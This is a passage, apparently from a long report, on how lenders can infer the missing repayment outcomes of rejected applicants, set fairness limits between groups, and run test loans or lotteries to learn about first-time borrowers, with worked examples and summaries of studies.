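Kozodoi and colleagues report no results by group. The data included credit bureau ratings and counts of earlier loans, so comparing new and experienced borrowers looks feasible. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether the 0.018 gain in AUC came from better ranking of people with no credit history or of people Monedo already had plenty of data on.

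### Correcting the test

The larger gain came from using rejected applicants to test the model. Kozodoi and colleagues treated each rejected applicant's old score as a rough probability of default and used it to randomly label the applicant as defaulting or repaying. They measured the model's performance on accepted and rejected applicants together and averaged the results over many draws. This method also relies on guessed outcomes, but an error in one label doesn't pass into the model.

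They compared each estimate with the model's true performance on the random sample. When they tested on accepted loans only, the typical error was 0.123 for AUC and 3.6 percentage points for the bad rate. With the averaged labels, the errors were 0.011 and 1.3 points. In the simulations, a lender that tested on accepted loans expected a bad rate of about 1% and got 21%. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* cites research showing that tests on approved applicants also mismeasure a lending model's fairness among all applicants.

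Kozodoi and colleagues put the value of better training at $2.97 per loan and of better testing at $29.27, about ten times as much. They assumed a $375 loan at 17.33% interest, with half the money lost on a default. The loan size and interest rate follow US statistics on small loans, and the researchers say the loan size and loss rate also reflect Monedo's business. On these terms a lender breaks even at a bad rate of about 30%. Testing matters so much because a lender that underestimates its bad rate will approve far too many people.

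Better testing may be worth less than ten times as much as better training. The $2.97 figure for better training matches the gain over reweighting, and the same arithmetic gives about $3.90 for the gain over ignoring rejected applicants. Kozodoi and colleagues also say that better testing adds at most 5.67 cents per dollar lent, or about $21 on a $375 loan. At that limit, better testing would be worth about seven times as much as better training, or about five and a half times if better training is worth $3.90.

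### Hand and Henley's objection

The statisticians David Hand and William Henley asked in the title of a 1993 paper whether reject inference can ever work. They argued that it can't without new information. For applicants with the same recorded characteristics x, the default rate is

P(default | x) = P(approved | x) × P(default | x, approved) + P(rejected | x) × P(default | x, rejected).

The lender knows every quantity on the right except the last one, and approved loans place no limit on it.

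Labels taken from the lender's own model don't improve it in either case. If outcomes are missing at random, rejected applicants default at the same rate as similar approved borrowers, so the model was already right. In the parcelling example with a factor of 1, the default rate among first-time applicants is 15% both before the analyst adds labels (6/40) and after (60/400). If outcomes are missing not at random, the labels are wrong in the same direction as the model that produced them.

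Defenders can reply that the argument holds only for a model flexible enough to fit every kind of applicant, with plenty of data on each. Real models make trade-offs that favour the people who dominate the training data. Even without repayment outcomes, the characteristics of rejected applicants indicate where accuracy is needed. Monedo's results support this, since several methods raised AUC on applicants whom the lender had approved without scoring. But the improvement was small, and Kozodoi and colleagues call reject inference a hard problem with modest potential.

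Hand and Henley's point still holds after the Monedo study for another reason. The methods in the table range from harmful to helpful, and the random sample showed which were which. A lender without one could easily have chosen the jointly fitted Heckman model, which is better justified in theory when officers use private knowledge, and ended up with six more bad loans in every hundred.

A lender can get new information by buying later credit records for the people it rejected and seeing how they handled other loans, though *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) describes this as unrealistic for some institutions. The records would also be empty for a first-time applicant whom every lender refused.

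Bücker examined another possible source, a fact that predicts repayment but played no part in approval, which statisticians call a shadow variable. If approved borrowers differ from all applicants on such a fact, even after allowing for everything that did drive approval, the difference must reflect whatever the lender knew about repayment. An earlier analysis of the German bank, which Bücker co-wrote, used months at the current address. Bücker has now found that it hardly predicts repayment, scoring 0.33 on a test of strength where 10 is the usual minimum. Of the bank's 13 recorded characteristics, the four that plausibly played no part in approval scored 3.0 or less. Only the credit bureau score passed, at 16.8, but the bank had relied on it heavily.

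The result was the same with Lending Club's 2014 data. We would expect this because a lender that wants to avoid defaults uses every fact that predicts them, so the facts it leaves unused don't. A lender might do better with alternative data that it began to collect only after making its decisions, provided the new data have no other link to what its officers knew.

### Bounding the missing outcomes

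A lender that can't estimate the missing default rate can instead work out a range for it. The widest range assumes nothing and, for the first-time applicants, runs from 1.5% to 91.5%. Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, narrows such ranges with a single stated limit, Γ. It is the largest factor by which the odds of default may differ between rejected and approved applicants with the same recorded characteristics. If approved applicants default at a rate p, then similar rejected applicants default at a rate between

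p / (p + Γ(1 − p)) and Γp / (1 − p + Γp).

When Γ is 1, both ends of the range equal p and outcomes are missing at random. With p at 15% and Γ at 2, the range is 8% to 26%, or 29 to 94 defaulters among the 360.

The lender can also calculate how large Γ would have to be to change its decision. It breaks even at a default rate of 20%, which is odds of 0.25, and the odds among its approved first-time borrowers are 6/34, or 0.18. Lending to all 360 is therefore profitable if Γ is below about 1.4. For the safest band, the limit is 4.75, though that figure rests on only 20 loans. Bücker estimated that the odds of acceptance at the German bank were 939 times as high for future repayers as for future defaulters, which is the same odds ratio as Γ, and the bottom of his range was 1.6. If Γ were 1.6, the lender could defend approving the safest band but not the whole group, and if it were anywhere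 near 939, the lender could defend neither.

Mansouri applied the method to 390,644 applications to Lending Club in 2012, of which 53,367 became loans with known outcomes. He compared three models by the average squared gap between the predicted chance of default and the actual result, over the worst 5% of cases. On approved loans alone, a logistic regression that counted each default twice did best, with an average of 0.661. Including rejected applicants, with Γ set to 1, raised its average to 0.813 and made it the worst of the three, behind an ordinary logistic regression (0.805) and a collection of decision trees (0.733).

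These figures depend on extrapolation. Lending Club had funded none of the 180,903 applicants with credit scores below 660, so there was no observed default rate to apply Γ to. Mansouri instead extended a model fitted to funded loans to these applicants. A lender that has never approved a first-time borrower would have to do the same, and its range would be centred on an untested estimate.

He also ran a test on finished loans, whose outcomes were known. In each of 20 runs, he hid about 55% of the outcomes, with defaults and repayments unequally likely to be hidden (a true Γ of 3). An analyst who assumed the outcomes were missing at random would have declared a winner in all 120 comparisons between pairs of models and been wrong in 16. With Γ set to 3, the stricter of his two measures was correct in 37 of 60 comparisons and undecided in the other 23. A lender would still have to pick a model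 in those 23 cases, but it would know that the data weren't enough to show which was better.

### Whether estimated outcomes repeat past exclusion

Advocates of financial inclusion see reject inference as a way to reach people whom lenders wrongly refuse. Mirpourian (2024) takes this position in *Tackling Credit Fairness and Missed Business Opportunities with Reject Inference*, a guide for Women's World Banking, a non-profit that works on women's access to finance. *Reject Inference*, the abstract of a 2025 study on the website of the University of Edinburgh's credit research centre, points out that estimated labels might instead amplify existing bias if lenders rejected some protected groups disproportionately. The researchers plan to test standard methods on Lending Club data and then on an industry data set that records a protected characteristic directly, but the abstract gives no results.

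First-time borrowers are 40% of the invented lender's applicants but 71% of those it rejected (360 of 510), so any pessimism about rejected applicants falls mainly on them. Some methods build in this pessimism. Fuzzy augmentation, as Ribeiro and Raimundo describe it, enters each rejected applicant in the training data twice, as a repayer weighted by the estimated chance of approval and as a defaulter weighted by the chance of rejection. If their estimated chance of approval averaged 10%, the 360 would count as 36 repayers and 324 defaulters. The method therefore treats a past refusal as evidence of default. It had the lowest AUC of any method on one of Ribeiro and Raimundo's two data sets.

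Confident Inlier Extrapolation resembles bias-aware self-learning. In each round, an outlier detector picks out the rejected applicants who look like known repayers or known defaulters, and a classifier labels those with the most confident predictions. In its developers' tests on Lending Club loans from 2009 to 2012, ignoring rejected applicants usually gave the highest AUC, and the new method came within one percent of it. The AUC was calculated only on accepted loans, so it can't show whether a method helps rejected applicants.

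Ribeiro and Raimundo therefore also used kickout, which is the share of defaulters displaced minus the share of repayers displaced when rejected applicants compete with accepted ones for the same number of places. Suppose a model trained without rejected applicants accepts 100 people, of whom 20 default. A new model gives some of those places to people the lender once rejected, displacing 10 of the 20 defaulters and 8 of the 80 repayers. Kickout is then 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. Confident Inlier Extrapolation had the best average kickout in most years, while most of the other methods scored around zero or below.

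Kickout is a weak test of inclusion, however, because it counts only the people who lose a place. The 18 who replace them have no known outcomes, and the score would be 0.4 whether they all repaid or all defaulted. Ribeiro and Raimundo say that reject inference allows a better evaluation of marginalised communities, but they leave measuring the effect on those communities to future work.

The two most successful methods also both get better results by not labeling the applicants who look least like existing customers. This is statistically sensible, but many first-time borrowers will be among those applicants, and the final model then learns nothing new about them.

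Labels that overstate default risk also stay wrong longer than labels that understate it. If the analyst uses a factor of 2 when the true factor is 1, the middle band appears to have a default rate of 38%, with 2 observed defaults and 36 inferred ones among 100 people. The lender stops lending to the band, refuses 80 people who would have repaid, and never sees a loan that could correct the figure. If the analyst uses 1 when the true factor is 2, the lender approves the band and loses about 900 on the 90 people it would otherwise have rejected, but it discovers the error within a year or two and can correct it by retraining. Bücker reports a related result from Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026), who found that when a lender retrains repeatedly with reject inference, accuracy can rise while recall, the share of relevant cases that the model catches, collapses.

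## The case for limiting differences between groups

Neither an accurate model nor a good estimate of the missing outcomes obliges a lender to approve more of the people it now turns away. Some researchers therefore want the objective itself to limit how far approval rates or error rates may differ between groups. The lender still minimises its prediction error L, but only among models that keep the gap small:

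minimise L, subject to |rate for group a − rate for group b| ≤ ω,

where ω is the largest gap the lender will tolerate. The choice of rate matters a great deal, and for first-time borrowers the missing outcomes put some rates out of the lender's reach.

### Three ways to compare groups

A = 1 means that the lender approves an applicant, and Y = 1 means that the applicant would repay. G is the applicant's group, and S is the model's score, expressed as a chance of repayment.

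Demographic parity requires equal approval rates across groups:

P(A = 1 | G = a) = P(A = 1 | G = b).

Equal opportunity requires equal approval rates among people who would repay:

P(A = 1 | Y = 1, G = a) = P(A = 1 | Y = 1, G = b).

Calibration within groups, on which the case for accuracy relies, requires that for every score s and group g

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s.

Kumar, Hines and Dickerson (2022), in *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms*, connect these measures to different views of what is unfair. Demographic parity suits someone who thinks the groups do not differ in the qualities that matter, such as reliability, so any gap in approvals must come from the model or its data. Equal opportunity allows approval rates to differ if repayment does, and it resembles how American courts have compared qualified applicants. For calibration, they cite the legal scholar Deborah Hellman's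 idea that everyone is entitled to the most accurate test available. But they object that calibration does not account for which mistakes the lender makes, while discrimination law treats refusing a qualified applicant as much more serious than approving an unqualified one.

Equal opportunity and calibration are also calculated from recorded defaults, regardless of what caused them. If a lender charged one group higher interest and this caused some of its members to default, a model could satisfy either measure and still give them lower scores because of how the lender treated them.

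### Why the measures conflict

Bayes' rule links the approval rate among people who would repay to three simpler rates. In any group,

P(A = 1 | Y = 1) = P(A = 1) × P(Y = 1 | A = 1) / P(Y = 1).

A group's true positive rate is its approval rate times the repayment rate of its approved loans, divided by the repayment rate the group would have had if all its applicants had been approved.

Suppose that 90 of the 150 rejected applicants with credit files would have repaid, as would 252 of the 360 rejected first-time applicants. Adding the borrowers who did repay gives 495 repayers among the 600 applicants with files (82.5%) and 286 among the 400 first-time applicants (71.5%). The lender approved 75% of applicants with files, including 405 of the 495 repayers (82%).

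Suppose the lender now wants both demographic parity and equal opportunity. Demographic parity requires it to approve 75% of first-time applicants, or 300 people. Equal opportunity requires those 300 to include 82% of the 286 applicants who would repay, or 234. So 78% of the approved first-time borrowers repay, compared with 90% of approved borrowers with files, and the lender loses 300 on them (234 × 10 − 66 × 40). A lender with calibrated scores and a single cut-off at 80% could not make these decisions, because at least 80% of the people it approved in each group would repay. It would have to lower the cut-off for first-time applicants or give up either demographic parity or equal opportunity.

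The conflict is sharper for equalised odds, a stricter version of equal opportunity that also requires equal approval rates among people who would default. Kumar and colleagues note that a model generally can't satisfy both equalised odds and calibration. Suppose that in both groups, a certain score is twice as common among repayers as among defaulters. Before scoring, the odds of repayment are 495 to 105, or 4.7, for an applicant with a credit file and 286 to 114, or 2.5, for a first-time applicant. The score doubles these odds to 9.4 and 5.0, which correspond to repayment rates of 90% and 83%. Because the same score corresponds to different repayment rates, it can't be calibrated for both groups. The conflict disappears only if the groups repay at the same rate or the model predicts perfectly.

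### What the missing outcomes hide

For the invented lender, the three measures look like this, if 45 of its 450 borrowers with files defaulted as before.

| | Outcomes needed | With a credit file | First-time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | None | 75% | 10% |
| Approval rate among people who would repay | Everyone's | 73% to 100% | 9% to 100% |
| Repayment rate of approved loans | Approved borrowers' | 90% | 85% |

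Demographic parity is the easiest limit to enforce and audit because a lender can measure it without repayment outcomes. The lender can see that the gap in approval rates is 65 percentage points.

Measuring equal opportunity also requires knowing whether rejected applicants would have repaid. The lender approved 34 first-time applicants who repaid. If all 360 rejected first-time applicants would also have repaid, it approved 34 of 394 repayers, or 9%. If none would have, it approved all 34, or 100%. The gap between the groups' approval rates among repayers could be anywhere from 91 points against first-time applicants to 27 points in their favour.

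That range overstates the lender's uncertainty. First-time repayers could have been approved at the same rate as repayers with files only if at least 348 of the 360 rejected applicants would have defaulted, which is hard to believe. If 15% of the 360 would have defaulted, the lender approved 10% of first-time repayers, and if 30% would have, it approved 12%. So under any plausible assumption about the missing outcomes, the lender can be fairly sure that a large gap exists. It could be much less sure that a gap was small, which it would have to show to meet a limit such as ω = 5 points.

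A lender can check calibration only on approved loans. If the model predicted 85% for the 40 approved first-time borrowers, it was exactly right about them, but this is no evidence about the 360 who were rejected. A strict cut-off makes the problem worse, since every approved borrower scored at least 80%. The lender never finds out whether applicants who score 60% would repay 60% of the time, even though it rejects people based on such scores.

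*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* shows that some conclusions hold without any assumption about why outcomes are missing. It measures accuracy by the share of wrong decisions in each group, and fairness by the gap in approval rates. A rule is on the frontier if no other rule does better on one of these measures without doing worse on another. The method tests whether any possible set of missing outcomes would put the lender's current rule on the frontier. If none would, it constructs a single replacement that makes fewer wrong decisions in both groups and does not widen the approval gap, whatever the missing outcomes are.

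Such guarantees are easier to get where the lender has approved most applicants. If it approved 80 of 100 similar applicants and 72 repaid, then at least 72% of the 100 would repay, so rejecting any of them is more likely than not a mistake. Among the 400 first-time applicants, the share who would repay could be anywhere from 8.5% to 98.5%, so the method can guarantee little about them.

### Correcting for guessed outcomes

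A lender that wants equal opportunity has to fill in the missing outcomes somehow. Valdrighi and colleagues worked out how errors in the guesses distort the gap that the lender then measures. The lender uses the real outcome for each approved applicant and a model's prediction for each rejected one. Write r for a group's rejection rate, ε for the amount by which the model overstates repayment among the group's rejected applicants, and φ for the group's repayment rate after the lender has filled in the gaps. The approval rate among apparent repayers is then

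true approval rate among repayers × (1 − r × ε / φ).

Suppose the model predicts that 85% of the 360 rejected first-time applicants would repay, but only 70% would. Then r is 0.9, ε is 0.15 and φ is 0.85, so the correction factor is 0.84. The lender measures 10%, but the true figure is 12%. Suppose the model also predicts that 90% of the 150 rejected applicants with files would repay, but only 60% would. The factor for that group is 0.92, and the lender measures 75%, but the true figure is 82%. The lender therefore reports a gap of 65 points between the groups, when the real gap is 70.

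The error was twice as large for people with credit files, 30 points against 15, but it distorted their figure less because the lender rejected far fewer of them. Guesses distort the figures most for groups that the lender mostly rejects. A model trained to shrink the measured gap can also do so by exploiting the errors, without treating anybody better.

To be sure that the true gap is below ω, a lender has to keep both the measured gap and the distortion below about half of ω, and somewhat lower for equal opportunity. The lender can't observe ε, so Valdrighi and colleagues estimate an upper limit for it from past approved applicants, weighted to resemble the rejected ones. The lender can then reduce the distortion by predicting better or by rejecting fewer people in the group for which it trusts its predictions least. Valdrighi and colleagues' algorithm does both while optimizing for profit.

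They tested it in a simulation based on historical FICO data for Black and white Americans. Each applicant had one of ten score levels, and nearly half of the Black applicants started in the lowest two. Approved applicants moved up a level if they repaid and down a level if they defaulted, while rejected applicants stayed at the same level. The simulated lender gained 0.2 on a repaid loan and lost 0.8 on a default, so it broke even at an 80% repayment rate, as the invented lender does.

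A lender that pursued only profit had an equal opportunity gap of 38 percentage points. Three methods designed to limit disparity or obey other constraints still had gaps of 30 to 41 points, because they measured the gap among approved applicants, where it is always zero. The new algorithm reduced the gap to 3 points according to the results table, or 5 according to the text. A comparison method that had access to the true gap reduced it to 5. The lender started with 1,000 units of money and ended with an average of 1,246 using the new algorithm, compared with 1,625 when it pursued only profit.

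The result is encouraging for the method but provides little evidence about people without a score, since everybody in the simulation had one. The theory also assumes that the lender has sometimes approved applicants of every kind it rejects. One version of the algorithm relaxed this assumption by always rejecting applicants to whom it gave less than a 25% chance of approval, and it still kept the gap to 5 points. A lender that had never approved anyone without a credit file would depart much further from the assumption. Valdrighi and colleagues acknowledge that learning by making live decisions may not be feasible where the stakes are high.

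### Choosing among equally accurate models

Critics of group limits worry that the limits discourage firms from improving their predictions. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (Fang, Chen and Ansell, 2026) cites work by Fu and colleagues (2022) in which requiring equal impact reduces what firms gain from a more accurate model. The firms then invest less in accuracy, which can leave everyone worse off, including the group the rule was meant to protect.

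A lender can sometimes avoid the trade-off, because many different models may predict almost equally well. Statisticians call these the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The lender first finds the lowest loss it can achieve, L*, then accepts any model whose loss is within a small tolerance of it, and picks the one with the smallest disparity:

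minimise disparity, subject to L ≤ L* + tolerance.

Models with similar overall accuracy can treat first-time borrowers very differently. Suppose two models predict a 90% chance of repayment for everyone with a credit file, but one predicts 85% for every first-time applicant and the other 79%. With the cut-off at 80%, the first model approves all 400 first-time applicants and the second rejects them all. Their log losses on the 490 known outcomes are 0.3331 and 0.3340, a difference of 0.3%, so a developer who compared the two on accuracy might consider them interchangeable.

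Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova adapted this search to missing outcomes in their 2021 paper, *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*. They assumed that outcomes were missing at random so that they could estimate loss and disparity over all applicants. In the example, if the lender reweights its loans so that first-time borrowers count for 40% of the total, the model that rejects them all is 1.3% worse than the other, and a tolerance of 1% now excludes it.

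The researchers illustrated the method with 7,414 applications to Commonwealth Bank, in Australia, from people who were new to the bank. The bank had funded 44.9% of the applications, and 2.0% of the funded loans, only about 67, defaulted within five months. The researchers compared applicants from disadvantaged regions with the rest. They simulated outcomes for the test because nobody knew how the unfunded applicants would have repaid. Testing only funded applicants understated the disparity.

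The study demonstrates a procedure and a common testing error, but it can't show how much disparity a bank could remove. The missing-at-random assumption may also fail, as it may when reweighting is used for reject inference.

Searching for the least disparate model poses a further risk for first-time borrowers. The search will favour approving people for whom the data are least informative, because approving them barely lowers measured accuracy. In the example, it would choose the model that approves all 400, which loses money on the 360 rejected applicants if more than 20% of them would default. The lender would learn their default rate only after making the loans.

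*Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) points out that US anti-discrimination law may oblige lenders to search for less discriminatory models, but cautions that the claimed benefits of the Rashomon set may not appear in practice. One claimed benefit is that if lenders chose different models from the set, an applicant misjudged by one lender would have a better chance with another. In *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues ask whether developers can pick a good model arbitrarily or have to look deliberately for a fair one. The example gives a good reason to look, because an arbitrary choice could give first-time applicants either everything or nothing.

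### Whether to name first-time borrowers as a group

Most of this research compares groups defined by race or sex. First-time borrowers are not a legally protected group, although they overlap with several. Albanesi and Vamossy found that young, low-income and minority borrowers more often have short credit histories, and migrants usually arrive without a record that a local bureau can read.

Limits on differences between protected groups can leave out first-time borrowers, even if a lender adopts them to reach those borrowers. Suppose 500 of the invented lender's applicants belong to an ethnic minority, of whom 280 have credit files and 220 are first-time applicants. Of the other 500, 320 have files and 180 are first-time applicants. If the lender approves 75% of applicants with files and 10% of first-time applicants, it approves 232 minority applicants and 258 others. It can then achieve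 demographic parity by approving 26 of the 70 minority applicants with files it had rejected, without approving any more first-time applicants.

Naming first-time borrowers in the objective would prevent this. It is also practical, because lenders already know who has no credit record. By contrast, Kumar and colleagues explain that US rules barred lenders from asking about race or sex for most loans other than mortgages, so lenders there often have to guess who belongs to a protected group. Coston and colleagues set some precedent for using a group that the law does not list. They used disadvantaged regions, and one version of their objective names the disadvantaged group. Whether the law allows a lender to set different rules for such groups is a separate question.

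Demographic parity, however, is a poor fit for first-time borrowers. The usual argument for it is that race or sex should have no bearing on repayment, which is harder to claim about a lack of borrowing experience. First-time borrowers also range from graduates with good salaries who have never needed a loan to people whom every lender has refused. A lender with a target for first-time approvals could meet it by approving the graduates.

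Valdrighi and colleagues extend their method to combinations of characteristics and limit the difference between the best-treated and worst-treated groups. A lender could use this to separate first-time applicants by income or sex, but it would soon have too little data. Dividing the invented lender's 40 first-time borrowers into four groups would leave about ten loans in each, with only six defaults across all four.

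A lender can get much of the benefit of limiting differences between groups by measuring its models' results for first-time borrowers separately, without promising them equal approval rates. It would report their approval rate and the range of possible values for equal opportunity, and give them their full share of the weight in training. Reporting these figures would reveal a model like the one in the example that rejects all first-time borrowers, even though its overall log loss is only 0.3% worse than that of the model that approves them. A binding limit on differences in approval rates makes more sense once the lender has enough repayment outcomes to know roughly how many of the people it rejects would repay.

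### Equalising the effort needed for approval

The measures so far compare decisions at a single point in time. Fang and colleagues propose comparing how much rejected applicants would have to change to get approved next time. An applicant's effort is the smallest weighted change in their circumstances that would raise their score to the cut-off. Effort parity requires the average effort among rejected applicants to be the same in each group.

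For a logistic regression, the score in log odds is a weighted sum of the applicant's features. If z is the applicant's score, t the cut-off, w the model's weights and W a table of how costly each feature is to change, the effort is

(t − z) / ‖W^(−1/2) w‖,

provided the applicant can actually make the changes. Take someone with a 70% chance of repayment (log odds of 0.85) who faces a cut-off of 80% (1.39). If income is the only thing they can change, and each extra $1,000 adds 0.05 to the score, they need to earn about $10,800 more. The measure needs no repayment outcomes beyond those used to train the model, so a lender can calculate it for every rejected applicant.

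Fang and colleagues studied 9,195 US mortgages made in 2018 to borrowers who reported their sex. About 93% of both women and men avoided a serious default, and their credit scores were almost the same, but the women had lower incomes. Even a model with nearly equal approval rates put rejected women further from the cut-off, on average, than rejected men. Adding a penalty for this gap to the training objective more than halved it, with little change in AUC. A version that allowed one change to cause others, such as a higher income lowering the ratio of debt to income, cut the gap by over 90% but predicted less well and raised expected losses.

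The evidence has important limits. Everyone in the data had received a mortgage, so the "rejected" applicants were actual borrowers whom the model rated as risky. The results also depend on the costs in W, which the researchers choose. The average effort of a group's rejected applicants also falls when the lender rejects more people who only just miss the cut-off. Fang and colleagues suggest that something like this may have happened, since their model seems to have tightened its standards for marginal applicants when it equalised effort. A lender could therefore narrow its effort gap by rejecting people it would otherwise have approved, so it would need to track approval rates as well.

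For first-time borrowers, the measure depends on which features the model uses. One rejected borrower in the study had a credit score of 662, and each of the five suggested routes to approval involved raising that score, earning more, borrowing less and adding a co-borrower. Someone without a credit score can't raise it. If a model gives a lot of weight to past repayment, a first-time applicant may need a loan before they can make the change that would help most. Fang and colleagues assign prohibitively high costs to features that people can't change, and a lender could treat credit history the same way for people who have none. The average effort among first-time applicants would then show how far they could get by changing only their income, savings and debts.

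## The case for lending in order to learn

The objectives described so far take the missing outcomes as given, but a lender can obtain some of them by approving a controlled share of the applicants its model would reject and seeing who repays. Computer scientists call this exploration. A lender that explores aims for profit over several rounds of lending, so a loan that loses money on average can be worth making if its outcome improves later decisions enough.

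### The feedback loop

Without exploration, a mistaken rejection can last indefinitely. Suppose the first-time borrowers whom the invented lender approves have a true default rate of 15%, so that lending to them is profitable. The lender stops lending to the group after any year in which more than 20% of its 40 loans to them default. Nine or more will default by chance in about 14% of years, so the lender has a 52% chance of shutting out the whole group within five years. It then collects no more outcomes from the group and cannot discover the mistake from its own data. Pooling several years of data would make this mistake less common, but no easier to undo.

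In *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) proved that if a lender starts with a cut-off that is too strict, and each retrained model approves nobody whom the previous one would have rejected, the lender never reaches the best cut-off, however many loans it makes. Some training methods change a model only in response to errors, so a model that makes no errors on past loans will not start approving anyone new.

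Real models sometimes approve new kinds of applicant because they extrapolate from the people in their training data. Kilbertus and colleagues tested how well this works by simulating a new bank that knows applicants' FICO scores but not how likely people with each score are to repay. The bank breaks even when 70% of its borrowers repay. It sets an initial cut-off, fits a logistic regression to the resulting loans, and then approves everyone with a predicted chance of repayment above 70%. Initial cut-offs of 650 or more led to essentially useless decisions, no matter how much data the bank collected, while lower cut-offs led to nearly optimal decisions. The strict cut-offs also produced equal approval rates for Black and white applicants, so checking only demographic parity would not have revealed the problem.

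### What a test is worth

Suppose the invented lender's 360 rejected first-time applicants would default at either 12% or 30%, and the lender considers the two rates equally likely. At 12%, a loan gains 0.88 × 10 − 0.12 × 40 = 4 on average. At 30%, it loses 5. Lending to all 360 therefore loses 180 on average, so a lender that has to decide now does best by lending to none of them and earning nothing.

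Suppose the lender picks 60 of them by lottery, lends to those 60, and waits for the results before deciding on the other 300. If the default rate is 12%, it makes 240 on the test and 1,200 on the rest. If the rate is 30%, it loses 300 on the test and stops. The average is (1,440 − 300) / 2 = 570. The test loans lose 30 on average, and the profit comes from the later loans.

This assumes that the test always reveals the right rate. The lender should expect about 7 defaults among the 60 in the good case, where the true rate is 12%, and 18 in the bad case, where it is 30%. It does best to carry on if it sees 11 or fewer. By chance, it will still stop wrongly about 5% of the time in the good case and carry on wrongly about 3% of the time in the bad one. Allowing for both errors, the test is worth about 520.

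| Test loans | Value if the test is always right | Value allowing for misleading results |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 670 | 430 |
| 60 | 570 | 520 |
| 120 | 420 | 410 |

A small test is cheap but often misleading, while a large one is reliable but results in too many bad loans if the rate is 30%. The true rate could also lie between the two rates considered. If it were 19% or 21%, the test would barely help the lender decide, but a wrong decision would cost only 0.50 per loan.

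The 300 are better thought of as similar people who will apply next year, because this year's applicants won't wait a year for a decision. The calculation therefore depends on next year's applicants resembling this year's, which they may not if the economy changes.

Real lenders could be in either case. At Monedo, 66% of the loans granted without scoring went bad. But when the economists Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman worked with a South African lender, they found that loans to people below its usual approval level could still be profitable, according to IPA, a non-profit that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes.

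### A lottery at First Macro Bank

*Microcredit in Theory and Practice* (Karlan and Zinman, 2011) describes how First Macro Bank, which made three-month loans to small traders on the outskirts of Manila, approved some applicants by lottery. Between February 2006 and November 2007, scoring software gave each applicant 0 to 100 points. It rejected everyone below 31, approved everyone above 59, and approved the rest at random, with a 60% chance for scores of 31 to 45 and an 85% chance for scores of 46 to 59.

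The lottery covered 1,601 of the 2,158 applicants who met the bank's basic requirements, and all but 18 of them were new to the bank. Some had probably borrowed elsewhere and so were not first-time borrowers, but the bank used no credit bureau data in its scores. The software approved 1,272 of the 1,601. A third of the resulting loans were late at some point, and the bank wrote off 7.4%.

Loan officers saw only "approve" or "reject", and neither they nor the applicants knew that chance played a part. Even so, one officer found the software's files and changed the lottery results and the application data. Audits caught this by checking approval rates and comparing the data with the handwritten forms, and the researchers dropped that branch from the study.

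The study is good evidence that an ordinary bank can run such a lottery, but weaker evidence that the lottery pays for itself. Karlan and Zinman say the results feed into better scoring and higher profits, though they measured how loans affected borrowers and not how much the scoring improved.

### Recording each applicant's chance

A lender can give applicants different chances of approval, as long as it records each applicant's chance. An applicant with approval probability π counts 1/π times if approved and zero times if not. Each applicant therefore counts π × 1/π = 1 time on average, so the weighted results give an unbiased estimate of what would have happened if the lender had approved everyone.

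Suppose the hypothetical lender makes test loans to 40 of the 180 rejected applicants in the safest band and to 10 of the 90 in each of the other two bands.

| Band | Rejected | Tested | Weight | Defaults | Weighted defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safest | 180 | 40 | 4.5 | 2 | 9 |
| Middle | 90 | 10 | 9 | 2 | 18 |
| Riskiest | 90 | 10 | 9 | 3 | 27 |
| All | 360 | 60 | | 7 | 54 |

The raw default rate is 7 in 60, or 12%, which looks comfortably profitable. The weighted rate is 54 in 360, or 15%. The raw figure is too low because the lender tested more of the safest people.

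Reweighting for reject inference uses the same arithmetic with estimated approval rates. With a lottery, the lender sets the chances of approval itself, so outcomes are missing at random by design. Kilbertus and colleagues use the recorded chances to estimate what any other decision rule would earn, including one the lender has never tried. Valdrighi and colleagues' method for limiting group differences needs varied approvals, which lotteries also supply.

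A very small chance of getting a loan is nearly as bad as no chance, because a single default by someone who had a 1% chance counts as 100.

After the lottery at First Macro, 351 of the 1,272 approvals never became loans, because officers found discrepancies when they checked the applications or because applicants changed their minds. The bank's repayment data therefore describe people who passed those checks and still wanted the loan. That may be the group a lender cares about, but an applicant's chance of getting a loan was lower than the 60% or 85% chance of approval set in the software.

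Recording the same facts about every applicant before deciding whether to lend also helps, because an analyst can't fully repair mismatched records later. Mansouri points out that Lending Club's public files list the amount requested for rejected applicants but the amount lent, sometimes after a reduction, for funded ones.

### Testing just below the cut-off

A lottery among all rejected applicants includes some who are very unlikely to repay. *Adaptive bounded exploration and intermediate actions for data debiasing* (Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh, 2025) limits the lottery to a band just below the cut-off. The lender approves everyone above the cut-off, a random share of the people in the band, and nobody below the band. After each batch of loans, the lender updates its estimates of how scores are distributed among repayers and among defaulters, then moves the cut-off and the band.

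The bottom of the band, LB, depends on the estimated scores of people who would default. Let F(s) be the share of them who score below s, θ the cut-off, and ω a reference score that the lender chooses. The rule is

F(LB) = 2F(ω) − F(θ).

If 60% of would-be defaulters score below ω and 70% score below the cut-off, the band starts at the score that 50% fall below. Half of the defaulters in the band should then score below ω and half above it. If most fall on one side, the lender shifts its estimate in that direction.

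Yang and colleagues prove that a lender that never explores will overestimate the scores of both repayers and defaulters, because it sees only high scorers, which can make its cut-off too strict. Testing within the band corrects the error in the long run if each distribution has a single peak and only one unknown quantity. In their simulations, a lottery among everybody below the cut-off corrected it faster. The lottery also made fewer wrong decisions overall, but it did worse when mistakes further from the cut-off counted for more.

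A further test of the method used census data, with high earners standing in for people who would repay. The method corrected most of the estimates, but the data included only 1,080 high earners who were not white, too few for the estimate for that group to reach its true value. A small lender could likewise have too few first-time borrowers to correct its estimate for them.

The band also depends on a score that distinguishes between applicants. If a model gives all 360 rejected first-time applicants the same 71.5% chance of repayment, the band includes either all of them or none, and if it includes none, the lender learns nothing about them. A limit on group differences that lowers the cut-off for a group also narrows the band beneath it, which slows learning about that group.

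### Testing where the model is least certain

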